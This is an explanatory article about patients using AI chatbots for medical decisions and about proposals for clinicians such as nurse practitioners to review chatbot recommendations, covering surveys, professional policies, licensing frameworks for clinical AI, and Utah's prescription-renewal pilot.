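# Patients who take medical decisions to AI chatbots, and clinicians such as nurse practitioners as checkers

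## Patients who ask chatbots for medical decisions, and who could check the answers

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will answer medical questions from anyone. Many of these questions call for a decision about a particular person, such as what a symptom means, whether to see a doctor, or which drug to take. Usually no clinician sees the answer. One proposed safeguard is to have a licensed clinician, or checker, review the chatbot's recommendation and approve, change or reject it. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training and a licence to diagnose and prescribe, are one candidate for this role. The value of this checking depends on how patients fare without it, how many errors checkers catch, what their time costs, and who is responsible for the errors they miss.

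In an invented but ordinary case, a 31-year-old woman feels burning when she urinates on a Saturday evening. She asks a chatbot what it is and whether she needs to see someone, adding that her back is sore too, probably from moving a sofa. The chatbot answers that she most likely has a simple bladder infection, should drink plenty of water, and can wait until her clinic opens on Monday, so she waits. A bladder infection is the most likely explanation, but pain in the back or side can also mean that the infection has reached a kidney and needs prompt treatment. If it has, the answer is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition needs.

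### Information, recommendation, action

The chatbot gave her an individual recommendation, which is a diagnosis or treatment plan for one particular patient. It could have given only general information, such as a list of the common causes of painful urination, which applies to anyone. A system connected to a pharmacy could go further and act, by sending in a prescription for nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic commonly used for bladder infections. Nitrofurantoin does not reach high enough levels in kidney tissue to treat an infection there, so after the same wrong diagnosis she would take the drug and wrongly believe it was treating her infection.

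In the United States anyone may publish a web page about bladder infections, but state law allows only licensed professionals to diagnose and treat individual patients. In 1951 Congress also barred pharmacies from dispensing certain drugs without a licensed practitioner's prescription, because the drugs are unsafe to use without a practitioner's supervision. One reason for these rules is that a patient cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one by reading it, and by the time the outcome shows, the harm may be permanent. Another is that the right answer depends on facts she may not have mentioned, such as whether she has a fever, is pregnant or is allergic to an antibiotic, and a professional has a duty to find out. A licence attaches such duties to a person who has passed examinations, works within a scope of practice (what the law allows that kind of professional to do, and under whose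 supervision), and can lose the licence or be sued after a bad mistake.

Lawmakers and regulators are working out how far this reasoning extends to software. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), a bulletin from the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that at least five states passed laws in 2026 that restrict AI in mental health care, and that these generally require a licensed human to provide the therapy. In October the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a workgroup on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no physician supervision. Its recommendations will not be binding, but state boards and legislators could draw on them.

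The companies present their products as sources of information, not medical decisions. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a feature that lets US users connect their medical records, describes the product as support for professional care, not a replacement, and encourages people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. In practice the distinction is hard to maintain, because users can ask the same question for either purpose. The woman might type "can a bladder infection cause back pain?" and apply the answer to herself. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) sorted 15,555 real health conversations by purpose in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* and thought that some personal worries had probably been phrased as general questions.

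### Who asks, and how many never see a clinician

In May 2026, 29% of US adults told KFF (2026) that they use AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Use was most common among people under 50, higher among Hispanic than White adults, and differed little by income or education. But NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

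An earlier poll by KFF (2026), conducted in February and March, covered the past year and found 32%. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports from the company's own survey that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or healthcare within three months, nearly double KFF's share in a quarter of the time. KFF doesn't sell a chatbot, and its sample was nationally representative, so its figure is safer to rely on.

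OpenAI's own counts are the main source for worldwide use. In January 2026 the company said that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT a healthcare question. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from the same month, put the weekly total at more than 230 million. That total had passed 300 million by 23 July, when OpenAI opened the records feature to US users. These figures include questions about exercise routines and lab jargon as well as decisions like the woman's.

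In two studies, most health conversations with chatbots were not requests for a diagnosis, but a large minority came close to one. Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, classified over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and found that nearly one in five concerned the user's personal symptoms or conditions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. General information was the largest category in every country, at 28% to 49% of health conversations, and questions about symptoms or managing a condition made up roughly a third. The volunteers came from a crowdsourcing site and do not represent their countries. Among US adults, KFF found that 16% had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, as the woman did. About 13% had uploaded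 personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, and people who do that rarely want general information.

Speed is the most common reason people use AI for health. Of those who had done so in the past year, 65% told KFF that wanting quick information or support was a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. About one in five named the cost of a visit as a major reason. A similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, and among users under 30, 38% had this problem. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from late 2025, in which 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

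OpenAI also reports that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. A clinic that keeps those hours on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, so the share is close to what we would expect if conversations were spread evenly across the week. Even so, a checker who worked only office hours would be absent when most of the questions arrive.

Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider; for mental health, the figure was 42%. People who asked about physical health and did not follow up make up roughly 12% of all US adults and 21% of those under 30. West Health found that 84% of recent users still saw a provider, but that could include visits they would have made anyway. Its more telling result is that 14% of recent users skipped a provider they would otherwise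 have seen, because of the AI's answers. West Health projects this to about 14 million Americans, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate of 66 million users, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

Skipping a visit is not necessarily a bad outcome. Many questions do not need one, and 19% of recent AI users in West Health's poll said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But a poll cannot show whether a woman who skipped a visit had a bladder infection that cleared up or a kidney infection.

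In June 2026, only 3% of the 3,488 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own. Another 47% would accept it if a human did a final review, and 41% were not open to it at all. For ordering prescription refills, 17% were open to AI acting on its own, 53% would accept it with a final human review, and 21% were not open to it at all. People were probably more open to AI ordering refills, even though a refill is an action and a diagnosis only a recommendation, because a refill repeats a decision a clinician has already made. It is harder to explain why only 3% were open to AI diagnosing on its own when 16% asked an AI whether to seek care, but people who consult a chatbot may not think of it as diagnosing them.

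### What a nurse practitioner may do

A nurse practitioner (NP) is a registered nurse with a master's degree or doctorate and a licence to diagnose, treat and prescribe. Other registered nurses carry out treatment, monitor patients and often staff telephone advice lines, but they do not ordinarily diagnose diseases or prescribe drugs. Someone who approves a chatbot's answer such as "bladder infection, five days of nitrofurantoin" is diagnosing and prescribing, so she needs a licence that covers both. Physicians and physician assistants could also check these answers.

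How much an NP may do alone depends on the jurisdiction. More than half of US states let NPs, or at least experienced ones, diagnose and prescribe independently. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston clinic where the 15 NPs treated patients without direct oversight from the senior physicians. Resident physicians, who are still in training, needed a senior physician to oversee their final plans.

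Other states require the NP to have a written collaborative agreement with a physician. The NP still sees patients and makes decisions, but the agreement typically sets out what the NP may treat and prescribe, when the NP must consult the physician, and how the physician will review some of the NP's charts afterwards. Under direct supervision, the physician has more control. The physician delegates the authority to treat or prescribe, can overrule the NP, and is responsible for how the NP uses that authority, but does not usually have to be in the room.

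If an NP reads the woman's conversation and wants to send her to urgent care that night, her authority to do so depends on the state. In an independent-practice state, she can change the advice on her own authority. Under a collaborative agreement, she can do the same if the agreement covers it, but one written for an ordinary clinic may not mention reviewing a chatbot's output. Under supervision, a physician has to take responsibility for her decision. The rules of the state where the patient is generally apply, so a chatbot with users in fifty states would need checkers licensed in all of them.

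### The forms of checking

Currently, almost nobody who asks a general-purpose chatbot has the answer checked. The woman reads that she can wait until Monday, and nobody else knows she asked. A system that also sent the prescription to the pharmacy, without a clinician reviewing each case, would be an autonomous clinical AI.

At the other extreme is live monitoring, in which a clinician watches the conversation and can stop it. Brodeur and colleagues did this when they tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, on 100 patients who already had urgent care appointments. A physician followed each chat over a shared screen, with instructions to step in if someone seemed at immediate risk of harm, the exchange caused serious distress, the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. No physician had to step in. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because staff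 had already screened out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and zero stops in 100 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The physician also spoke with each patient straight afterwards to correct any errors, so safety did not depend on the stop criteria alone. A physician watching the woman's chat would see the mention of a sore back and the advice to wait, and would step in, but this kind of monitoring would take one clinician's full attention for the length of every conversation.

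Review before release needs less of the clinician's time. The chatbot's draft answer goes into a queue, and the woman receives nothing until a checker approves it. A careful checker notices the back pain, asks whether she has a fever, and replaces "wait until Monday" with "go tonight". This works only if a checker is on duty on Saturday evening, since an answer that arrives on Monday morning is no better than the advice to wait. And if she had never mentioned her back pain, a checker who read only the transcript would have had no reason to change the advice.

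With review after release, the woman gets her answer at once, and the checker looks at it soon afterwards, say on Sunday morning, and phones her. If the answer was wrong, she has lost a night instead of a weekend. That is often good enough for advice but may not be for a prescription, because she could have taken two doses by then, and a single dose can harm her if she is allergic to the drug.

With sampled review, checkers might read one conversation in twenty, which leaves a 95% chance that nobody reads hers. The sample does let them estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes. If they find that it keeps accepting patients' own explanations for back pain, the operator can correct the fault or withdraw the system, which helps women who ask later. An operator can also combine forms of review, for example by holding prescriptions for approval and sampling everything else.

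People disagree about what the law should require. One view is that a clinician should approve every recommendation before the patient receives it. Another is that states should license AI much as they license nurse practitioners, with close review at first and less as the system proves safe. A third is that the law should not require human review, because the requirement would keep help from people who have no other source of it and because a reviewer can change a right answer to a wrong one.

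## The case for a clinician approving every recommendation

Physicians' organisations in the United States make this case most forcefully, mostly about prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The board argues in its letter that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), whose 163,000 members are internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board in support of close oversight. It objects to any plan that lets AI approve renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability".

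The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, takes a broader and less definite position. In its August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, it lists five responsibilities that it expects physicians to keep however the technology develops: preserving patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and training the next generation. The AMA expects individual tasks to change hands, and it wants physicians to help decide which ones technology can safely support and where human oversight remains essential. The framework does not require sign-off on each recommendation. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, was blunter about it in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, saying that "physicians have to be in the loop".

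In its other statements from 2026, the AMA supports physician oversight in general, but case-by-case approval only sometimes. In June its delegates adopted policies under which, as the AMA summarises them, AI should assist and not decide on its own, with physician oversight whenever anyone uses it in patient care. In October it published guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the guidance's central principle is that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence, and that oversight can change as the evidence does. Someone who wanted to license AI in stages could accept that principle.

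These groups all refer mainly to physicians, but most of their reasons apply to any clinician authorized to diagnose and prescribe. In its letter, the Utah board reserves refills for "properly licensed medical practitioners" but says at the end of the same paragraph that refills require a physician's authorization. Three of the board's eleven members are physician assistants.

In May, the AMA (2026) released an infographic and five suggested prompts for patients who already use chatbots. In the infographic, it warns people never to use AI in an emergency or rely on it for diagnosis or treatment decisions. One prompt has the patient describe her symptoms and ask for the common causes, how they differ, and which details would help narrow them down. The woman with the burning and the sore back might have done better with that prompt, since a good answer would have mentioned fever and back pain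 as signs of a kidney infection. She would still have had to apply the answer to herself, which is the step where she went wrong. Advice like this leaves the decision with the patient, whereas a rule that a clinician must approve every recommendation would have to bind the company that runs the chatbot.

AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports on a survey in which 81% of physicians said they use AI in their own practice. The physicians surveyed generally supported patients using AI for general questions about health and medication, but most were wary of patients using it for anything that calls for clinical judgment. Nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret their radiology or pathology results.

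### What a clinician can find out

The Utah Medical Licensing Board argues that even prescription renewals, which look like the easiest medical decisions to automate, need a check each time, because the patient may have changed since a clinician chose the drug and dose. It says someone has to look for side effects, new drug interactions and reasons to stop the drug, and decide whether the dose is still right. The American College of Physicians says the check should also cover laboratory monitoring, other illnesses and whether the patient is taking the tablets. It adds that a clinician can discover during a refill request that a condition is getting worse.

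Suppose a man has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for six years and asks for a 90-day refill. He feels well and reports no side effects. If his kidneys have weakened since his last blood test, the same dose could now raise his potassium to a dangerous level, and he would probably not notice until it affected his heart. A clinician who sees in his record that the last test was two years ago can order another before renewing the prescription.

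This argument assumes that the checker has information the AI lacks, or can get it. That is true of a clinician who knows the patient, has the record open and can order a test. It is much less true of someone in a review queue who reads only the transcript, because that person has only the information the chatbot had. A chatbot connected to the patient's medical records, as ChatGPT now can be in the United States, may have more of her history than a remote checker does. A physical examination is harder to replace, but a remote checker cannot do one either. The checker could message the woman to ask about a fever, but could not take her temperature, press on her back or test her urine.

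Critics of AI clinics make a related point in *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* (Bebinger, 2026). They say a primary care doctor learns over years about a patient's family and whether she can afford follow-up care and get to the appointment, and that a chatbot lacks this information. This is a good argument for having a regular doctor, but a weak one for having a clinician who has never met the patient check the chatbot's recommendations.

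The argument also assumes that clinicians reassess patients when they sign. The Utah board says that each refill requires a reassessment, but gives no figures on how often practitioners do one. If a doctor renews the lisinopril without opening the record, the man is no safer than he would be with software that did the same, and software could at least be programmed to block a renewal when the last blood test is too old.

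### Who answers for the decision

When a doctor approves the wrong treatment, the patient knows whom to complain to. The risk of a lawsuit or a lost licence also gives the doctor a reason to read each recommendation carefully before approving it. The American College of Physicians says that AI prescription renewals leave open who is responsible when a patient is harmed, and it wants responsibility clearly assigned before anyone reduces physician review.

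Nobody can discipline a chatbot in this way, and physicians' groups don't want states to act as if they could. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* says that AI cannot be. A resolution that reached the AMA in March 2026 asked it to draft model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also sought a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

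However, the AMA does not want physicians to bear all of the responsibility. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November AMA delegates adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The association will also seek laws that protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation. This approach makes sense for most medical products, since a surgeon who implants a faulty pacemaker did not build it and usually could not have detected the fault. A checker's position is different because her job is to detect the fault. If the chatbot tells the woman to wait until Monday and a checker approves the message, both the product and the checker were wrong.

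The AMA's October guidance has a more useful test for such cases. As Kallur describes it, accountability should follow each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent harm. Under this test, a checker who had ten minutes to read the whole transcript would carry a good deal of responsibility. If the company gave her only twenty seconds and a two-line summary, she would carry much less and the company would carry more. So a licensed person's name on the decision makes patients safer only if she has the time and information to refuse, and otherwise mainly gives the company somebody to blame.

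Accountability is possible without a clinician looking at every case. A hospital laboratory is accountable for thousands of automated blood results that no doctor checked individually, and a company or a supervising physician could be accountable for a chatbot in the same way. Those who want a clinician to approve every recommendation therefore need a further reason why the responsible person must see each one.

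### Stopping errors before they reach the patient

The reason to have a clinician approve each recommendation before release is that the wrong answers she catches never reach the patient. Every other form of review finds some errors after the patient has read the advice or taken the drug, and a lawsuit years later doesn't reverse an injury such as kidney damage.

Sending only the difficult cases to a clinician relies on the AI to identify them. Goodman and Morgan describe this problem in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026). With a human in the loop, a person checks the output and takes the final action. With a human "on the loop", the AI works independently and passes unusual cases to an expert, who doesn't see the problems it fails to detect. Goodman and Morgan think AI is much worse at signalling uncertainty than at passing medical exams.

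The woman's conversation is the kind of case they have in mind. She offered an innocent explanation for her back pain and the chatbot accepted it, so it had no signal that the case was unusual. A system that forwarded only its doubtful answers would have sent hers without a clinician's review. A rule that forwards every mention of back pain would be easy to design, but somebody has to think of each such rule beforehand.

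All this assumes that the checker notices the error. The American College of Physicians itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The college raises this as a reason to be careful with AI, but the bias affects clinicians who read AI recommendations, and that is the checker's job. Goodman and Morgan identify another weak point in the hand-off from AI to doctor. If the chatbot gives the checker a summary that reads "painful urination, no other symptoms of note", she doesn't learn about the back pain, and even a very alert reader would approve the advice to wait.

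The college also cautions against treating agreement between an AI and its physician reviewers as proof of safety. Both can miss the same thing, and a high overall rate of agreement can hide a few dangerous mistakes. In Utah, the reviewers rejected some of the renewals that the AI had approved, or asked for more information, and the college takes this as a reason to keep the reviewers. Their objections show that they were not approving everything automatically, but only the patients' later health could show whether they were right to object.

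The college wants independent, peer-reviewed studies in ordinary clinics with representative patients before anyone reduces review. These should measure the significant problems that the system misses, its wrong approvals and refusals, and any worse results among groups that medicine has served badly. The college opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" such evidence exists, and even then it asks for "appropriate physician oversight". It does not say whether reading a sample of cases would be enough.

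### Clinics that already work this way

Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital chain in Massachusetts, launched Care Connect in September 2025 on software from K Health. Bebinger followed one of the service's patients, Tammy MacDonald. Her doctor had died, and she was running out of blood pressure medication. She had called ten practices near her home. None was taking new patients, though a few offered a first appointment in a year and a half or two years.

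MacDonald downloaded the app, asked for an appointment, and spent about ten minutes telling the AI why she wanted to see a physician. The software then sent a summary of the chat to a primary care doctor. It also suggests a diagnosis and treatment plan to the doctor. MacDonald saw the doctor by video a day or two later. Helen Ireland, the physician who manages the programme, says doctors still make all decisions about patient care. The service does not take emergencies or patients who need a physical examination, and it refers people who need tests or imaging to the network's clinics and laboratories.

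Care Connect gives the clinician more information than a review queue would, because the doctor talks to the patient and can ask about whatever the summary left out. A study funded by K Health of its software at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, found that physicians were better than the AI at adjusting treatment as they learned more from the patient. The woman with the sore back would be a reasonable candidate for the service, which runs around the clock. A doctor on video could ask her about fever and send her for a urine test that night.

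Doctors disagree about how much further it should go. Ireland says the remote doctors can manage chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford's medical school, thinks the safest use for now is for urgent complaints such as rashes and urinary infections. He thinks people with several chronic illnesses need a human who sees them regularly.

In France, the company Alan pairs its medical chatbot, Mo, with doctors who review its replies. In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) thank 13 physicians who work with Mo every day. Alan's technology company paid for the study, and five of the authors are employees with stock options, so favourable results would be more convincing if an outside group repeated them. Mo is a closer example of clinicians checking a chatbot than Care Connect is, because Mo's patients talk to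 the AI. How well the review protects them depends on how soon it happens. A doctor who reads a reply 15 minutes after the patient does can still correct bad advice about a sore back, but may be too late for someone with chest pain who was told to lie down.

### From professional policy to law

Legislators have so far gone furthest in mental health. KFF reported that at least five states passed laws in 2026 that generally require a licensed human to provide therapy. This is stricter than a review requirement, which would let a chatbot draft the advice and a therapist approve it. Under the new laws, a therapist's approval may not be enough.

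The AMA's June policies also oppose insurers using autonomous AI in place of physician review when deciding what to cover, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. Physician review is easier to justify here than for chatbots, because an insurer has a financial interest in refusing claims, and a patient whose claim is refused loses coverage she would otherwise have had. The main objection to requiring approval for chatbots is that a patient may also be worse off if she can't get an answer until a doctor approves it.

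### The limit of clinicians' time

In mid-December each of Care Connect's 12 doctors was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day, or at most 600 in total if all 12 worked the same day. The hospital network had 15,000 patients without a primary care provider when MacDonald signed up. By OpenAI's count, more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT a health question each day. If a third of them want advice about their own symptoms or condition, roughly the share Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found among their volunteers, approving the answers at Care Connect's pace would take about 270,000 doctors working every day.

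Reading a draft takes less time than a video visit. At two minutes each, a checker could review 240 drafts in an eight-hour day, and the number of checkers needed would fall to about 55,000. But two minutes leaves little time to open a record or ask the patient a question. Those were the main reasons for having a clinician check, so the case for it weakens as checking gets faster.

Supporters can reply that the review doesn't have to happen during the conversation. MacDonald talked to the AI for ten minutes with no doctor present, and the doctor then started from a summary. Google's researchers extended this approach with g-AMIE, a version of their diagnostic chatbot that interviews the patient but withholds its advice until a clinician approves it. A clinician can review a batch of drafts at a convenient hour, or from another time zone if she has the right licence. This saves time because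 the AI has already taken the history and nobody has to wait for patients to type. But a clinician still needs a few minutes to read each draft, so the number of clinicians still limits the number of patients.

Delay also harms some patients much more than others. A man who asks for his lisinopril a week before it runs out can safely wait two days for approval, but the woman with a possible kidney infection could become seriously ill in that time. A sensible system would tell her to seek care that night without waiting for approval, but that would be an individual recommendation no clinician had checked. Supporters could make an exception for advice to get help sooner, since a mistake there usually means an unnecessary trip to urgent care. The exception would work only if the chatbot recognised that her case was urgent, which it failed to do in her conversation.

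## The case for licensing AI like a nurse practitioner and reducing review as it proves safe

In some US states, nurse practitioners may work independently only after a period of supervision. According to *Mapping Nurse Practitioners' Scope of Practice Laws*, ten states had such a rule in 2019, with periods ranging from 1,040 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to five years. Another 20 allowed independence from the first day. Some doctors and lawyers want to regulate medical AI in a similar way, with a clinician checking every case at first and checking less if the AI does well. Lighter checking would reduce the demand on clinicians' time, which is the main practical obstacle to having them approve every recommendation.

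### From nurse practitioners to software

*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) adapts the NP rules of three states for software. Massachusetts lets NPs practise independently, and the lowest-risk AI products would likewise work without a physician. Arkansas requires a collaborative agreement, so an AI under that model would follow a written protocol in which physicians choose which functions to switch on and how often to check them. Florida requires supervision, so an AI under that model could not act on any diagnosis or prescription until a physician had reviewed it.

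Their example is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under supervision, a physician reads every prescription before it goes out. Under a collaborative protocol, she might read every tenth prescription, or every one written for a child. She could also let a product treat ordinary high blood pressure on its own but be more involved when the patient has recently had a heart attack. The physician must be trained to oversee the product and must work in the relevant specialty at the practice that uses it.

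The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would decide how much oversight each product needs, with better evidence justifying less. Morrell and colleagues suggest that products for non-serious conditions could work alone, those for serious conditions would need at least a collaborative protocol, and those for critical conditions would always need supervision.

They expect independence for AI to bring the same benefits as independence for NPs. A systematic review they cite found that full independence for NPs increased access to care, particularly in rural and underserved areas, without lowering its quality. The gain in access could well be larger for AI, since software can treat many patients at once. But the finding about quality comes from studies of people who had trained on real patients and passed professional exams. It suggests that physician oversight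 added little to the care NPs gave, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much oversight would add to a chatbot's care.

Shachar returned to the idea three years later, when chatbots were already in wide use. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and Stern proposed a licence for AI, though they thought that letting it practise independently "may still be a stretch". Six months later, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licence for independent practice in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). They argue that the shortage of clinicians creates an urgent demand for systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They think a licence that depends on continuing clinical evaluation would meet that demand more safely than the existing rules.

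### How the licence would work

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a table from Bressman and colleagues' proposal that pairs each stage of a clinician's licence with an AI equivalent. Suppose a company wants a licence for a system that diagnoses bladder infections and prescribes antibiotics for them.

The system would first take a competence test for each function the company wants it to perform. The proposal calls these tests AI national board examinations. In a later article, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) says that a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can answer the questions well and still invent facts, go along with a patient's mistaken idea, or behave unpredictably with real patients. A useful test for this system would include cases in which a woman mentions a sore back and blames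 it on the furniture.

The licence would define the system's scope of practice: what it may do, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. For instance, it might cover bladder infections in adult women who are not pregnant and have no fever or back pain, and require the system to refer everyone else. Trang explains in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (2025) that the developer would obtain the licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would set the scope.

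The next step is a supervised period, or "residency", at accredited health systems with experience of AI, where clinicians would oversee the system's work with real patients. If it performed well, the licensing board could allow it more autonomy, one function at a time, so it might prescribe for simple bladder infections on its own while a clinician still approved its other advice. As the clinician's role shrank, the developer would take on more of the responsibility for mistakes. Each hospital would also decide which of the licensed functions to use, much as it decides which operations each surgeon may perform, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a set standard.

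After that, the system would retake updated tests every year, and the board would review reports on its clinical performance. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while an NP's abilities change little from one month to the next. It would make more sense to repeat the tests before each new version reaches patients, with the yearly test as a minimum.

Finally, the board would take complaints about the system and could discipline it by putting it on probation, requiring the developer to fix it, or suspending or revoking its licence. A public database would list the systems the board had disciplined. Discipline could work better on software than on people in one respect, because a correction reaches every patient at once. But a chatbot that overlooks back pain also endangers more patients than an NP who does the same, since everyone who asks it is at risk until somebody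 notices the fault.

Bressman and colleagues would ideally give all this to a new federal digital licensing board. If Congress did not create one, the FDA could handle testing before release, selected health systems could run the supervised period, and state medical boards could handle discipline. A federal body could keep standards consistent so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states separately.

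### Why not leave it to the FDA?

The FDA regulates medical software as a device. A company states what the software is for, submits evidence that it does that job safely, and may then sell it for that purpose. Bressman and colleagues count more than 1,000 AI tools that the FDA has cleared this way, mostly for narrow tasks such as finding suspicious spots on a lung scan. This works because testers can measure how well a tool performs a fixed task. But a chatbot might interpret a blood test in one message and suggest a dose in the next, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do. Several companies may also share responsibility for one product, when one builds the model, another adapts it for medicine and a third adds a plug-in.

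Morrell and colleagues also describe poor reporting of incidents after a product goes on sale. The FDA estimates that people report only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices. Reporting could be even worse for a patient-facing chatbot, because patients often cannot tell that the advice was wrong.

The FDA could still regulate chatbots, but so far it has mostly chosen not to. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI model. He attributes this partly to companies working hard to keep their products from counting as devices, and partly to exemptions in the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that removed some clinical decision support software from device regulation. Congress wrote the decision support exemption for software that advises health professionals, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that advises patients. A general-purpose chatbot avoids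 regulation mainly because its maker describes it as a source of information, not a diagnostic tool.

That defence isn't available to software that renews prescriptions, and Bressman reads the FDA's guidance as classing such software as a device. Even so, in January the agency declined to comment on Utah's pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July, AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, told Politico that it might keep deferring to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or might eventually require the technology to comply. A company that relies on the FDA's inaction takes a risk, because the agency has not approved anything and could still intervene.

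Utah holds that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which states regulate, whether a person or an AI does it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the underlying law sums up the principle as "doctor, not device". Bressman and colleagues make the same comparison, although Bressman thinks Utah has applied it badly.

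### The federal bill and the Cicero bill

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system qualify as a prescribing practitioner if a state had authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill does not require a competence test or a supervised period, so the state and the FDA would decide whether to impose either. It would not legalise Utah's pilot in its current form, because Doctronic has no FDA clearance. Bressman reported in April 2026 that the bill was still in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

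*The AI Medical Services Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group based in Texas. It would create a new kind of licensed healthcare provider, a company that offers clinical services through AI. A company could hold a licence to advise on critical conditions, to act under a human clinician's supervision, or to diagnose and prescribe with no routine human oversight. Even the last licence would not allow it to prescribe controlled substances.

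Every new licence would be provisional for up to two years. To get a full one, the company would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent clinician in the same specialty. It would also need malpractice insurance and a medical director, and would have to keep a copy of each version of its software for two years so that investigators could replay a decision that went wrong. The bill bans advertising inside a consultation, which would protect patients if chatbot companies came to depend on advertising.

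This resembles the licence that Bressman and colleagues want, except that the supervised period is optional. The licensing board could require physicians to review a set number of cases first. It could also let an autonomous system treat patients under a provisional licence if they acknowledged that no human routinely oversees it. If the board missed its deadline for deciding on an application, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days.

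The board's rules favour approval too. The bill presumes that AI services are allowed unless somebody identifies a specific safety risk supported by data. Significant restrictions on what the AI may do would need a two-thirds vote and written findings, whereas other decisions would need a simple majority of the members present. Only one of the 11 members must be a physician and one a nurse, and four seats are open to experts in fields such as technology and health administration. The Cicero Institute defends these provisions as protection against professions that want to keep out competitors. Medical boards do have that conflict of interest. But the bill would make the regulator show why an AI should not treat patients without supervision, whereas an NP has to show that she is competent before she can do so.

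The woman with the sore back would probably gain little from the bill. It exempts AI that only gives advice about non-critical conditions, even when the advice goes directly to a patient. A bladder infection would normally be exempt, but a kidney infection might count as time-sensitive, so the chatbot could need a licence. How a condition is classified depends on how the patient presents and what information is reasonably available at the time. The chatbot had the information about her back pain but misread it, so lawyers could later dispute whether it had needed a licence for that conversation.

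### Utah's pilot with Doctronic

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive certain rules for a company while it tests a product. The office did this for Doctronic, whose existing telehealth service had patients talk to an AI before seeing a doctor. The Utah Medical Licensing Board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, although Becker's Hospital Review says the programme began in December. Fortune (2026) describes it as a year-long trial. State officials hoped it would lower costs, prevent gaps in treatment and ease the burden on doctors, especially in rural areas.

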